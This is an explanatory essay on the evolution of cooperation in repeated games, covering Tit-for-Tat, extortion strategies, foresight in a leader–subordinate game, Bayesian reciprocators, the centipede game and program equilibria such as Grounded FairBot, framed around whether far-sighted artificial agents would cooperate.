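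Generous Tit-for-Tat always cooperates after the partner has cooperated, and sometimes does so after the partner has defected. The probability of forgiveness, q, must not be too high, or defecting on a generous player would pay. In the donation form of the dilemma, a defection saves the partner c now and makes the generous player less likely to cooperate in the next round by 1 − q. It therefore costs the partner δ(1 − q)b in expectation, and defecting does not pay as long as

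q ≤ 1 − c/(δb).

A player can forgive more defections when its partners are more patient. If b is three times c, it can forgive up to two in three when δ is close to 1, and up to one in three when δ is 0.5.

Win-Stay, Lose-Shift recovers from a mistake differently. It cooperates after both players make the same move and defects after they make different ones, so when two players use it, a mistaken defection leads both to defect once and then return to cooperation. The strategy also exploits unconditional cooperators. After defecting by mistake against one, a player keeps defecting and earns 5 a round until the next mistake. This keeps unconditional cooperators from building up in the population. Persistent defectors, however, can exploit the strategy every second round.

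When Knight and colleagues gave each move in Axelrod's second tournament a 1% chance of going wrong, cooperation fell from 75% to 65% of moves. The ranking also changed considerably, with several programs rising from the middle to the top. Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of Tit-for-Tat. Knight and colleagues say the comparison is not quite fair, because many entrants would have designed their programs to handle mistakes if they had known to expect them.

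### Why no strategy stays on top

Defectors can invade a population of Tit-for-Tat players even when nobody makes mistakes. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes how this can happen in two stages, which García and van Veelen call an indirect invasion. When everyone plays Tit-for-Tat, nobody defects, so a player who always cooperates earns as much as the rest. Selection does not act against such players, so by chance they may become a large part of the population. Defectors can then spread by exploiting them.

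The share of the population that must always cooperate before defectors gain ground depends on the payoffs. García and van Veelen's simulations used payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a 0.75 chance of another round, so matches lasted four rounds on average. Players who cooperate with each other then earn an average of 12 a match. A rare defector earns 16 against someone who always cooperates and 7 against a Tit-for-Tat player, so defectors gain ground when more than five ninths of the population always cooperate. Greater patience (a higher δ) raises this threshold, but never above two thirds.

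Cooperation can return in a similar way. In a population of defectors, Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent's previous move, scores the same as everyone else and can spread by chance. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent's previous move can then invade, because it establishes lasting cooperation with Suspicious Tit-for-Tat.

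The simulations allowed almost any strategy to appear. Each strategy was a small program made up of a list of states. Each state specified a move and the next state for each possible move by the other player. Mutations added or deleted a state, or changed a move or a transition. The runs shown in the paper had 512 or 1,024 players and a mutation probability of 1 in 10,000. The average payoff rose and fell repeatedly as populations moved between cooperation and defection. The larger populations were at a Nash equilibrium almost all the time, but never stayed at one permanently. García and van Veelen report that indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the moves between equilibria in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

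This result undermines Axelrod's claim that cooperation is permanent. The claim holds only against defectors who invade directly. A 1993 study of 100 players found that cooperation emerged from a population of defectors, but most of its runs lasted 200 generations, too few to show whether cooperation would later collapse. Such collapses did occur in Axelrod's own 1987 simulation, although it had only 20 players and lasted at most 150 generations.

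García and van Veelen prove that every equilibrium of the repeated game can be displaced by some sequence of mutants, and conclude that cycles will occur however sophisticated the strategies are. This is a serious problem for the idea that evolution settles on cooperation, but less of one for an agent that chooses its strategy deliberately. In the simulations, players lose the habit of retaliating because nothing preserves it when there are no defectors, whereas an agent that understood why the habit mattered could keep it.

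The cycles also don't determine how much of the time a population cooperates. According to García and van Veelen, this depends more on which mutations arise than on how clever the strategies are. Models usually assume that any strategy is equally likely to mutate into any other. When García and Traulsen replaced this with other reasonable assumptions in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2012), they found less cooperation.

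### Predictable opponents

Mutation also affects how well players can predict one another. In *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) placed 1,024 players on a 32 by 32 grid, where each played one round with its eight neighbours each period. A player's genes set its probability of cooperating after each of the four results of the previous round. Each simulation lasted 500,000 periods and used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

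When mutations were rare and players stayed in the population for a long time, cooperation evolved. The typical cooperative player cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation, 23% after a partner had exploited it and 45% after mutual defection. Above a critical mutation rate, populations evolved towards defection. When Iliopoulos and colleagues abruptly changed the mutation rate mid-run, the population switched from defection to cooperation and back. They argue that a player's past experience is useful only if the strategies it meets are like the ones it has adapted to. Consistent with this, players who remembered two rounds instead of one kept cooperating at higher mutation rates.

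Replacing players more often also led to defection, but this is weaker evidence about predictability because it also shortens relationships. If 1% of players disappear in each period, a pair has about a 98% chance of meeting again, and if 10% disappear, the chance is 81%. Mutation does not shorten relationships, and the results for it suggest that cooperation among far-sighted agents may be fragile when other agents change quickly, for instance through frequent retraining.

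### Memory and group size

Stewart and Plotkin, in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, studied groups whose members can each contribute an amount C to a common pool. Each contribution produces a benefit B, which the group shares equally. In a group of n, a contributor gets back B/n from its own contribution, so its net loss from contributing is C − B/n in that round. With B = 1.2 and C = 1, this loss is 0.4 in a pair and 0.88 in a group of ten. Defection is therefore more tempting in larger groups, and a single defector is also harder to punish.

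Longer memory helped cooperation, mainly in small groups. A player who remembers several rounds can punish an occasional defection more effectively, so a larger share of cooperative strategies can resist invasion by other strategies. Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations of ten players whose memory could evolve, starting from one round. When the players met in pairs, memory grew longer, cooperators replaced defectors as the most common type, and the average payoff rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played together, memory reached only two rounds over 50,000 generations and defectors stayed in the majority. Even in conditions that favoured cooperation, populations kept moving between cooperation and defection.

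These results give some support to the argument from foresight, since an artificial agent can easily have a long memory. But the benefit of a long memory appeared in interactions between two agents, and the argument often concerns many agents whose choices all affect one another.

### When the payoffs change

Most simulations keep the payoffs fixed. In Stewart and Plotkin (2014), *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, they evolve along with the strategies. The players play the donation form of the dilemma, and a mutation that increases the benefit a player receives from cooperation also increases what the player pays to cooperate. In the main simulation, b = 1.25c + 1.75, starting from b = 3 and c = 1 in populations of 100. Some later combinations would be:

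| Cost c | Benefit b | Reward for mutual cooperation, b − c | Ratio b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 13 | 4 | 1.44 |

At first nearly everyone cooperates, so selection favours mutations that raise the reward for mutual cooperation. But these mutations also lower the ratio of benefit to cost (b/c), which determines whether cooperative strategies can resist invasion. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift can resist invasion only if the ratio is above 2. Generous Tit-for-Tat can do so only if the fraction of defections it forgives is below 1 − c/b, a limit that falls from two thirds in the first row to three eighths in the second. As the ratio fell in the simulation, defectors took over, and the average payoff often dropped even though the reward for mutual cooperation was higher than ever.

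Each mutation benefits the player that has it, but together the mutations destroy the conditions for cooperation, and the population has no foresight about where they are leading. Impatience cannot explain this collapse. Matches in the model go on forever and only long-run average payoffs count, so the players are in effect perfectly patient.

The result depends on how costs and benefits are linked. Stewart and Plotkin found that cooperation remained stable if benefits rose while costs stayed the same. When costs rose faster than benefits, populations became more cooperative even as the rewards of cooperation shrank. In another version, a player whose partner defected could recover part of the lost benefit. Cooperation again collapsed, but the game then changed until it was no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and most players eventually took turns cooperating.

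### Extortion

The strategies so far either cooperate on equal terms or defect. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can also force a partner into an unequal relationship. Their extortion strategies guarantee that whatever a player earns above the payoff for mutual defection is a fixed multiple of what the partner earns above it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a multiple of 3, the players' long-run averages satisfy

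extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (partner's average − 1).

One strategy that enforces this uses the following probabilities of cooperating.

| Result of the previous round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Extortioner cooperated, partner defected | 1/2 |
| Extortioner defected, partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in the other 4, averaging (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73. The partner averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 0)/11, or about 1.91. If the partner always defects, both average only 1. The partner's best reply is therefore to cooperate every time and accept the smaller share. Press and Dyson simulated a partner that made small changes to its strategy whenever they raised its score. In every run it ended up giving the extortioner its maximum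 score, and a longer memory would not have helped it.

Extortion works badly between extortioners. If each player's gain above 1 has to be three times the other's, both gains must be zero. The two eventually defect in the same round and never cooperate again. An extortioner also averages only 1 against Tit-for-Tat, which always ends up with the same average as its partner. An extortioner therefore does well only while it meets partners who give in, and the more it spreads in a single population, the more often it meets other extortioners.

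Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, showed the same weakness in a related coercive strategy, which holds any partner's average payoff at 2. It beats Win-Stay, Lose-Shift in every match, by about 2.45 to 2. But two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players earn 3 each, and both strategies earn 2 against a coercive player. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift therefore has the higher average in any mixture of the two, and it drove the coercive strategy to extinction from every starting share that Adami and Hintze tried.

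Population size matters because a strategy spreads by outscoring its rivals. In a population of two, an extortioner can succeed by outscoring its only partner, but in a larger one, its rivals can make up for their losses by cooperating with one another. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) found that selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer. In larger populations, extortioners could help cooperation to start. They do as well as defectors in a population of defectors, so they can spread by chance, and the cooperative strategy Win-Stay, Lose-Shift can then replace them.

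Generous counterparts of the extortion strategies do much better. A generous player accepts a larger share of any loss relative to full cooperation. For example, if its loss is three times its partner's, and the partner averages 2.5 instead of the full-cooperation payoff of 3, the generous player averages 1.5. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) reports that such strategies resisted invasion in all but the smallest populations, and that selection favoured them even when any strategy could appear.

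Extortion usually fails, with two important exceptions. One is when extortioners can recognise each other. Adami and Hintze considered players who cooperate with their own kind and extort everyone else. These players can displace defectors once they make up more than 20% of the population, though Adami and Hintze expect other players to evolve countermeasures, such as imitating the signal that extortioners use to recognise each other.

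The other exception arises when two separate populations play only against each other, so extortioners never meet other extortioners from their own population. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the organisms living inside them. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the hosts evolved more slowly, they evolved to extort and took more than 90% of the gains from cooperation on average. The organisms inside them adapted to the hosts' demands before the hosts had any reason to soften those demands, so evolving faster was a disadvantage.

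## What does predicting the other side's reaction add to patience?

A patient agent has a reason to give something up now only if it expects others to behave differently later as a result. The thresholds for Grim Trigger and Tit-for-Tat assume that the player already knows how its partner will respond. Models that treat prediction as a separate ability suggest that neither patience nor prediction has much effect alone. An agent with both may give something up now to secure cooperation it would otherwise neglect, but it may also use them to make others work for its benefit.

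### The leadership game

*Foresight in a Game of Leadership* (Perry and Gavrilets, 2020) studies a game between a leader and a subordinate. The subordinate can work, at a cost c, to produce a good worth b, or shirk. The leader takes a share θ of the good and the subordinate keeps the rest. The leader can also inspect, at a cost h. If the leader catches the subordinate shirking, it imposes a punishment d at a further cost k. Each cell shows the subordinate's payoff and then the leader's.

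| | Leader inspects | Leader does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Subordinate works** | (1 − θ)b − c, θb − h | (1 − θ)b − c, θb |
| **Subordinate shirks** | −d, −h − k | 0, 0 |

Perry and Gavrilets assume that the leader gains more from its share than it loses by inspecting (θb > h), and that the subordinate loses by working but would lose more by being punished. These assumptions hold, for example, when b = 5, θ = 0.8, c = 2, d = 3 and h = k = 1, so that θb = 4.

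| | Leader inspects | Leader does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Subordinate works** | −1, 3 | −1, 4 |
| **Subordinate shirks** | −3, −2 | 0, 0 |

The leader earns more in that round by not inspecting, whatever the subordinate does. The leader gets 4 instead of 3 if the subordinate works, and 0 instead of −2 if the subordinate shirks. A subordinate who expects no inspection shirks. The only equilibrium is therefore no inspection and no work, and both players get 0.

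Some kinds of prediction don't change this. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player moves at random, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the example, a level-1 subordinate expects an inspection half the time and works, because it would lose 1.5 on average by shirking and only 1 by working. But a level-1 leader never inspects, because inspecting is never its best reply, whatever the subordinate does. A level-2 subordinate foresees this and shirks, and higher levels of reasoning don't change either player's choice.

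Fictitious play, in which each player estimates from experience how often the other makes each move, also fails. Working is worthwhile for the subordinate only if the chance of an inspection is above a third. Suppose it starts by expecting inspections half the time and lowers its estimate by a fifth after each round without one. The estimate falls from 50% to 40% and then to 32%, so the subordinate works twice and then stops.

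In both cases the leader may predict the subordinate's next move correctly, but it treats that move as unaffected by its own behaviour. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) likewise distinguishes agents that treat other players' policies as fixed from agents that model how others will react to them.

### A leader that looks one round ahead

Perry and Gavrilets then gave the leader limited foresight. The leader gives a weight of ω to its forecast of the next round and 1 − ω to the present one. It forecasts that the subordinate will work next round if the leader inspects now, and shirk if it doesn't.

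Let y be 1 if the leader inspects and 0 if it does not, and let x be 1 if the subordinate is working now and 0 if it is shirking. Leaving out everything that an inspection now cannot affect, the leader's utility is

u = −(1 − ω)[h + k(1 − x)]y + ωθby.

The first term is the cost of inspecting now and the second is the value of the work it brings next round. If the subordinate is already working, inspection costs only h, and it is worthwhile when ωθb > (1 − ω)h, or

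ω > h/(θb + h).

If the subordinate is shirking, the leader must also pay for the punishment, so inspection is worthwhile only when ωθb > (1 − ω)(h + k), or

ω > (h + k)/(θb + h + k).

With θb = 4 and h = k = 1, the thresholds are 0.2 and 1/3.

| Weight on the next round | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | No inspection and no work |
| Between 0.2 and 1/3 | No inspection and no work; inspection and work |
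| Above 1/3 | Inspection and work |

These thresholds are modest. The weight of the next round relative to the present one is ω/(1 − ω), so they correspond to discount factors of 0.25 and 0.5. But patience has no effect here without the forecast. If the leader expected the subordinate to carry on regardless, the second term would disappear, and the leader would never inspect, even with ω = 0.9. The forecast also depends on patience to be useful, since a leader with ω = 0 gains nothing from it even when it is perfect.

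Foresight can also help with equilibrium selection. At ω = 0.25, both outcomes are equilibria. A leader that compares always inspecting with never inspecting will choose to inspect, because inspecting gives it a utility of 0.25 a round instead of 0. But a leader that considers only small changes to its current habits will move towards constant inspection only if it already inspects in more than a third of rounds. Otherwise, it will give up inspecting altogether.

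Leaders without foresight could also end up inspecting by copying leaders with higher payoffs, as long as subordinates always responded to the leader's previous move. But when players used reinforcement learning, repeating whatever had earned them high payoffs, Perry and Gavrilets's simulations always ended with leaders not inspecting and subordinates not working.

### Who benefits from enforcement

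Foresight leads to enforced work in Perry and Gavrilets's model, though they describe it as a route to cooperation. In the example, the leader gains 3 from enforcement and the subordinate loses 1. The subordinate would always prefer no enforcement, because the model assumes that the subordinate loses by working.

The leader can enforce work even when the subordinate loses more than the leader gains, because neither threshold depends on c, the subordinate's cost of working. If c rises from 2 to 5 and the punishment from 3 to 6, the subordinate loses 4 by working and the leader still gains 3, but a leader with ω above 1/3 enforces the work anyway. As with extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who understands how the other will adapt can use that knowledge to benefit itself.

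Perry and Gavrilets's conclusions did not change when the subordinate also had foresight, because its actions affect the leader much less than the leader's actions affect it. They had introduced this kind of foresight with colleagues in *Collective Action Problem in Heterogeneous Groups with Punishment and Foresight* (2018). The players in those simulations had no assigned roles but differed in strength, and the strong came to specialise in making the weak contribute.

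### Prediction in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma gives both players the same power to reward and punish, so it is a fairer test of whether prediction leads to cooperation on equal terms. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) built agents for the repeated game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They could separately vary how an agent predicted its partner, how many moves ahead it planned, and the weight λ it gave to its partner's payoff. An agent counts only its own payoff at λ = 0 and only its partner's at λ = 1.

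Better prediction did not make selfish agents (λ = 0) cooperate. Those that learned about their partners from experience mostly defected, much like those with a simpler model of the partner. The effect of planning further ahead depended on the partner, as the theory of repeated games would suggest. It greatly increased cooperation with Tit-for-Tat but slightly reduced it when the agent's model of its partner included little reciprocity.

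When both agents gave enough weight to each other's payoffs, they cooperated steadily, but when one cared much more than the other, it was exploited. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers an agent's own payoff by 2 and raises its partner's by 3. An agent that considers only the present round and gives its partner's payoff a weight of λ will therefore do it if 3λ > 2(1 − λ), or λ > 0.4. Because cooperating with a defector lowers its own payoff by only 1 and raises its partner's by 4, an agent above that value also cooperates with defectors, which can then exploit it.

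### Inferring what the partner values

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues dealt with this weakness by making an agent's concern for others depend on what it learns about them. Their strategy, the Bayesian Reciprocator, chooses the action with the highest value of

U = own payoff + B × partner's payoff,

where B is the agent's estimate of the probability that its partner follows this same rule. When B is close to 1, the agent values its partner's payoff as much as its own. When B is close to 0, it is selfish. If it can pay 1 to give its partner 3, for example, it does so when 3B > 1, so B must be above 1/3.

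The agent estimates B with Bayes' rule. It starts with B = 0.5 and divides the remaining probability equally among the other types of player in the competition. After each move, it multiplies each type's probability by the chance that this type would have made that move, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose Alice and Bob take turns deciding whether to give up 1 so that the other gains 3. Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator, and there are two other types of player: selfish players, who value only their own payoff, and altruists, who value everyone's payoff equally.

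- **Alice goes first and refuses.** A reciprocator or an altruist would have given, so she is probably selfish. If players make mistakes 2.5% of the time, Bob's estimate that she is a reciprocator falls from 50% to below 5%, and he refuses in turn.
- **Bob goes first and refuses by mistake, then Alice refuses.** A reciprocator in Alice's position would have taken Bob for a selfish player and refused too. Her refusal mainly rules out altruism, and Bob's estimate that she is a reciprocator rises to about two thirds.

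Tit-for-Tat would treat the two refusals the same way. To tell them apart, Bob has to consider what Alice believes about him, which depends on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on without end. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by having players track what an outside observer would conclude from the moves both players saw. Programs that could read one another's code might not need these inferences.

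The first evolutionary test used a Moran process with populations of ten, made up of reciprocators, selfish players and altruists. Each decision offered a random number of options with random costs and benefits. Fixed rules such as Tit-for-Tat could not take part, because no option was labelled "cooperate" or "defect".

| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| Private dealings, 2.5% of moves go wrong | Reciprocators are the most common type if pairs play three or more rounds; selfish players win in shorter games |
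| Private dealings, nine rounds | Reciprocators outcompete selfish players if fewer than 30% of moves go wrong |
| Each pair meets once, everyone watches | Reciprocators can withstand more than 20% of moves going wrong, but selfish players win if observers misread 7.5% or more |

Misread moves do more damage than mistaken ones because they lead players to different conclusions, while each assumes that everyone saw the same thing.

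A second test used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with populations of 100 and competitors that included Tit-for-Tat, Generous Tit-for-Tat, an extortion strategy and Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. Always Defect was the most common strategy when the Bayesian Reciprocator was absent, except when errors were very rare or cooperation was very profitable. Once added, the Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common strategy under most of the conditions tested, although Always Defect remained the most common when games were very short or errors were very frequent. The other cooperative strategies failed when more than 10% of moves were errors, but the Bayesian Reciprocator tolerated two to three times as many. It becomes more forgiving as it grows more confident in its partner, so a late defection does less harm to the relationship than an early one.

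This is strong evidence that understanding other players can help cooperation survive, but it doesn't show that a patient, selfish agent would cooperate. The Bayesian Reciprocator considers only the present decision, and it cooperates because it values its partner's payoff. The selfish players in the first test didn't plan ahead either. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake a reciprocator's behaviour without adopting it, but a selfish player who knew when the game would end could behave like a reciprocator until the last round and then stop giving.

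The strategy is also what Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call a "parochial cooperator", because it values the welfare only of players it takes to be like itself, which excludes altruists as well as selfish players. If it became certain that its partner would be generous to anyone, B would fall to 0 and it would give nothing in return. It is slow to reach this conclusion in private dealings, because altruists and reciprocators both start by cooperating, but it learns faster when it can watch how its partner treats players known to be selfish. People therefore could not count on such an agent's goodwill just by being kind to it.

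### Forecasting a shared resource

Perry and Gavrilets left open whether foresight would evolve in a population that lacked it. Tilman, Vasconcelos and colleagues studied a related question in *The evolution of forecasting for decision making in dynamic environments* (2022), where agents forecast changes in their environment instead of one another's reactions.

In the model, each agent uses either a low-impact or a high-impact strategy. The state of the environment, n, lies between 0 and 1 and gradually moves towards the share of agents using the low-impact strategy. Under the model's payoffs, the high-impact strategy has the higher payoff when the environment is in good condition, and the low-impact strategy does when it is in poor condition. Short-sighted agents consider only present payoffs and the environment responds slowly, so they switch strategies too late each time, and the population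 goes through cycles of decline and recovery.

Forecasters assume that n will keep changing at its present rate, and they discount future payoffs at a rate r. Since payoffs in the model are proportional to changes in n, a forecaster makes the same choice as a short-sighted agent would if the environment were already at

n + (rate of change of n)/r.

At r = 0.15, for example, forecasters act on the conditions they expect about seven time units ahead. A very impatient forecaster has a large r and pays almost no attention to the trend. Patience makes no difference if there is no trend to forecast.

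Tilman and colleagues made it hard for forecasting to spread, because forecasters give up a small, fixed amount of payoff and agents compare only present payoffs when deciding whether to become forecasters. Forecasters could still invade because they changed strategy at better times, though success depended on how many there were at first and when in the cycle they arrived. More patient forecasters were more likely to succeed. They never took over, because the environment became steadier as they became more common, which made forecasts less useful while the payoff they gave up stayed the same. In one example, forecasters settled at about 15% of the population. The cycles became much smaller but did not stop, and everyone's average payoff rose.

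A population made up entirely of forecasters ended the cycles but did not achieve the highest payoff available to it. In one of the paper's examples, the population settles with 71% of agents using the low-impact strategy and everyone earning about 1.8. If that share were fixed at 56%, the average would be about 2.0. But low-impact agents would then earn 2.4 and high-impact agents 1.6, so high-impact agents would have a reason to switch until the advantage disappeared. The group would do better with more high-impact agents in this case, and with fewer in the familiar tragedy of the commons. Both problems arise because each agent ignores how its choice affects everyone else's payoff. Better forecasts can't correct this, because the forecasts are already right in a steady environment. Tilman and colleagues conclude that forecasting prevents a "catastrophe of the commons" but that cooperation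 needs additional mechanisms.

### When exact reasoning loses

More precise reasoning about other players can also reduce cooperation, as the centipede game shows. Two players take turns deciding whether to take most of a growing pot or pass. *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the pot starts at 0.5 and doubles after every pass. The player who takes gets 80% of the pot, and the other player gets the rest.

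| Pot taken at | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Step 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Step 3 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Step 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Step 5 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Step 6 | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| Never | 25.6 | 6.4 |

At step 6 the second player does better by taking 12.8 than by passing and getting 6.4. Players who reason exactly work backwards from there, as in a repeated game with a known last round, so the first player takes the pot at step 1 and the players get 0.4 and 0.1. In most experiments, people stop between a third and two thirds of the way through.

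*Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) tested which ways of reasoning would evolve in this game. Players who reason zero steps aim for their own highest payoff and ignore the other player's choices. One-step reasoners choose the best reply to those players, two-step reasoners choose the best reply to one-step reasoners, and so on.

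| Steps of reasoning | As first player, takes at | As second player, takes at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Step 6 |
| 1 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
| 2 | Step 5 | Step 4 |
| 3 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
| 4 | Step 3 | Step 2 |
| 5 | Step 1 | Step 2 |

The table assumes that nobody makes mistakes, but in the simulations each step of reasoning had a fixed probability of error. Some players made mistakes in either direction, optimists erred only towards stopping later, and pessimists erred only towards stopping earlier. Other players always stopped as early as possible, which is what a player who reasoned without error would do. Each population had 100 players, who played in both roles and tended to copy others with higher payoffs.

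Saponara and colleagues chose two error rates that best matched experiments with people. At the 19% rate, optimists who reasoned one step took over the whole population under strong selection. At the 6% rate, optimists made up more than 60% of the population under strong selection, and two-step reasoning was the most common. The strategy of stopping as early as possible did not spread at either rate. With weaker selection and a 19% error rate, a calculation with the three most common strategies ended in a stable mixture of 60% one-step optimists and 40% players who did not reason at all.

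These results arise because mistakes add up over successive steps of reasoning, which makes deeper reasoning less reliable, and because the pot grows so fast that losing late can be better than winning early. The smaller share at step 6 is 3.2, twice the larger share at step 3. Optimists had no clear advantage in a four-step game, but they were in the majority at error rates of 11% to 20% with six steps and 5% to 20% with eight. In the earlier model by Lenaerts and colleagues, optimism also evolved when the pot grew, but a pot of constant size favoured neutral expectations and little or no reasoning.

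Limited reasoning has done well in other games too. In *Theory of Mind* (2014), Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau modelled players who estimate one another's beliefs while competing or coordinating. Players who did not consider others' beliefs died out. Evolution in the model led to a mixture of players who reasoned one or two levels deep, and deeper reasoners did not replace them.

The centipede results give the argument from foresight some support, because longer games with growing rewards favoured players who kept cooperating for longer. But these players did so partly because they misjudged when others would stop, and a more accurate agent would not make that mistake. An accurate agent would not necessarily stop at step 1, since its best choice depends on what its partner will do. If it plays first and correctly predicts that its partner will wait until step 6 to take the pot, it should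 take the pot at step 5. This doubles its own payoff from 3.2 to 6.4 and reduces its partner's from 12.8 to 1.6.

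## Can an agent reason its way to cooperation by running the simulation itself?

An evolutionary simulation shows which strategies spread through a population. An agent choosing its own strategy also needs a reason to think that the population resembles its partner, or that its choice will affect what others do. Without one, it can't conclude that it should cooperate just because cooperators prosper in its simulation. If agents instead simulate or inspect each other directly, cooperation is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. Whether they cooperate depends on which programs their designers choose and how much of the other each program can inspect.

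### From a simulated population to a choice

Suppose two agents each simulate a population of Tit-for-Tat and Always Defect players, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor δ of 0.9. As in the earlier ten-round matches, two Tit-for-Tat players earn 30 each and two defectors earn 10 each. When the two types meet, the Tit-for-Tat player earns 9 and the defector earns 14. The simulations differ only in the starting share of Tit-for-Tat players, which is 7% in one and 5% in the other. The table shows how that share changes.

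| Generation | First agent's simulation | Second agent's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 5% |
| 10 | 9% | 4% |
| 20 | 24% | 3% |
| 30 | 98% | 1% |

The dividing line is 1/17, or about 5.9%. Looking further ahead cannot settle the disagreement, because running either simulation for longer only makes its result more extreme. If the first agent plays Tit-for-Tat and the second plays Always Defect, they earn 9 and 14 respectively, when each could have earned 30.

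The starting share is an assumption about other players, and the simulation cannot supply it. The first agent can't learn much about its partner from the last generation either, because the 98% applies to players whose strategies have survived 30 generations of selection. If the real partner's strategy has not, the chance that it reciprocates is still 7%. That happens to be enough to justify Tit-for-Tat, since 1/17 (about 6%) is also the threshold for a single agent choosing between these two strategies, but the agent could have worked this out without simulating any generations.

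A result about a population can matter to a single agent because it may predict which other agents it will meet, for instance if companies keep the programs that earn the most and drop the rest. It can also matter because others might copy the agent's choice if it does well.

Even an accurate forecast of a cooperative population may not give an agent a reason to cooperate, because many of the cooperators may cooperate whatever the agent does. With the payoffs above, if the simulation predicts that more than four ninths of the population will always cooperate and the rest will play Tit-for-Tat, the agent earns more by always defecting than by always cooperating.

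### Two agents that simulate each other

An agent could simulate its actual partner instead of guessing about populations. But if the partner does the same, the first agent's simulation has to include the partner's simulation of the first agent, which includes another simulation of the partner, and so on. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that two programs never finish if each begins by running the other.

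In a single game, an agent that perfectly predicts the other's move would still defect if it simply chose its best reply, because defecting is the best reply to either move. To reach cooperation, the agent has to make its own cooperation depend on the other's. Theorists study how it could do this with program games, in which two designers each submit a computer program. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects, once. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither designer could do better by submitting a different one.

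Patience is irrelevant here because there are no later rounds. In this model, it is also the designers who reason strategically. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that the model leaves open how an agent should reason for itself, and they would like to see a learning system discover such a program on its own.

The main programs in this literature follow simple rules.

| Program | Rule |
|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperate if the other program's code is identical to its own; otherwise defect |
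| FairBot | Cooperate if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it; otherwise defect |
| PrudentBot | Cooperate if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against Always Defect; otherwise defect |
| Grounded FairBot | With a small probability ε, cooperate outright; otherwise run the other program and copy its move |

Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither designer gains by switching, because a CliqueBot defects against any other program, which then earns at most 1 instead of 3. But the programs must match exactly. In Filan's (2026) interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Oesterheld describes one designer who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if they are different, defect, else cooperate". The two programs have the same purpose but defect against each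 other. Two otherwise identical programs would also defect if one contained an extra space.

### Simulation that stops

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) introduces Grounded FairBot, whose small chance ε of cooperating outright is enough to end the regress. Suppose ε is 1% and both designers, A and B, submit this program. A's program might run as follows.

1. A's program draws a random number. The 1% case does not come up, so the program runs a copy of B's program to see what it will do.
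2. The copy of B's program draws its own random number. The 1% case does not come up here either, so it runs a copy of A's program.
3. This copy of A's program draws the 1% case and cooperates.
4. The copy of B's program sees this and cooperates.
5. A's real program sees that and cooperates.

B's real program runs its own chain. Every chain ends in outright cooperation, and each program copies the move of the one below it, so both real programs always cooperate. A chain contains 100 runs on average, counting the real program, and fewer than 1% of chains go beyond 500. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long run times among the method's weaknesses.

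Always Defect averages only 1.04 against Grounded FairBot, because it earns 5 in the 1% of games where Grounded FairBot cooperates outright and 1 in the rest. Submitting Grounded FairBot would have earned 3, and no other program does better with these payoffs as long as ε is at most a third.

Oesterheld compares the program to Tit-for-Tat, since it starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes it as simulating a repeated game. Each level of simulation corresponds to a round, and ε corresponds to the chance that the game ends, so an ε of 1% corresponds to a δ of 0.99. This is close to the scenario in the argument from foresight, because two agents that meet only once cooperate by simulating repeated dealings with each other.

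The result still depends on the starting move, which the simulation passes up the chain. Suppose the program instead *defects* outright with a probability of 1% and otherwise copies its simulated opponent. Two of these programs always defect against each other, because every chain ends in defection. If one of them meets Grounded FairBot, each cooperates about half the time.

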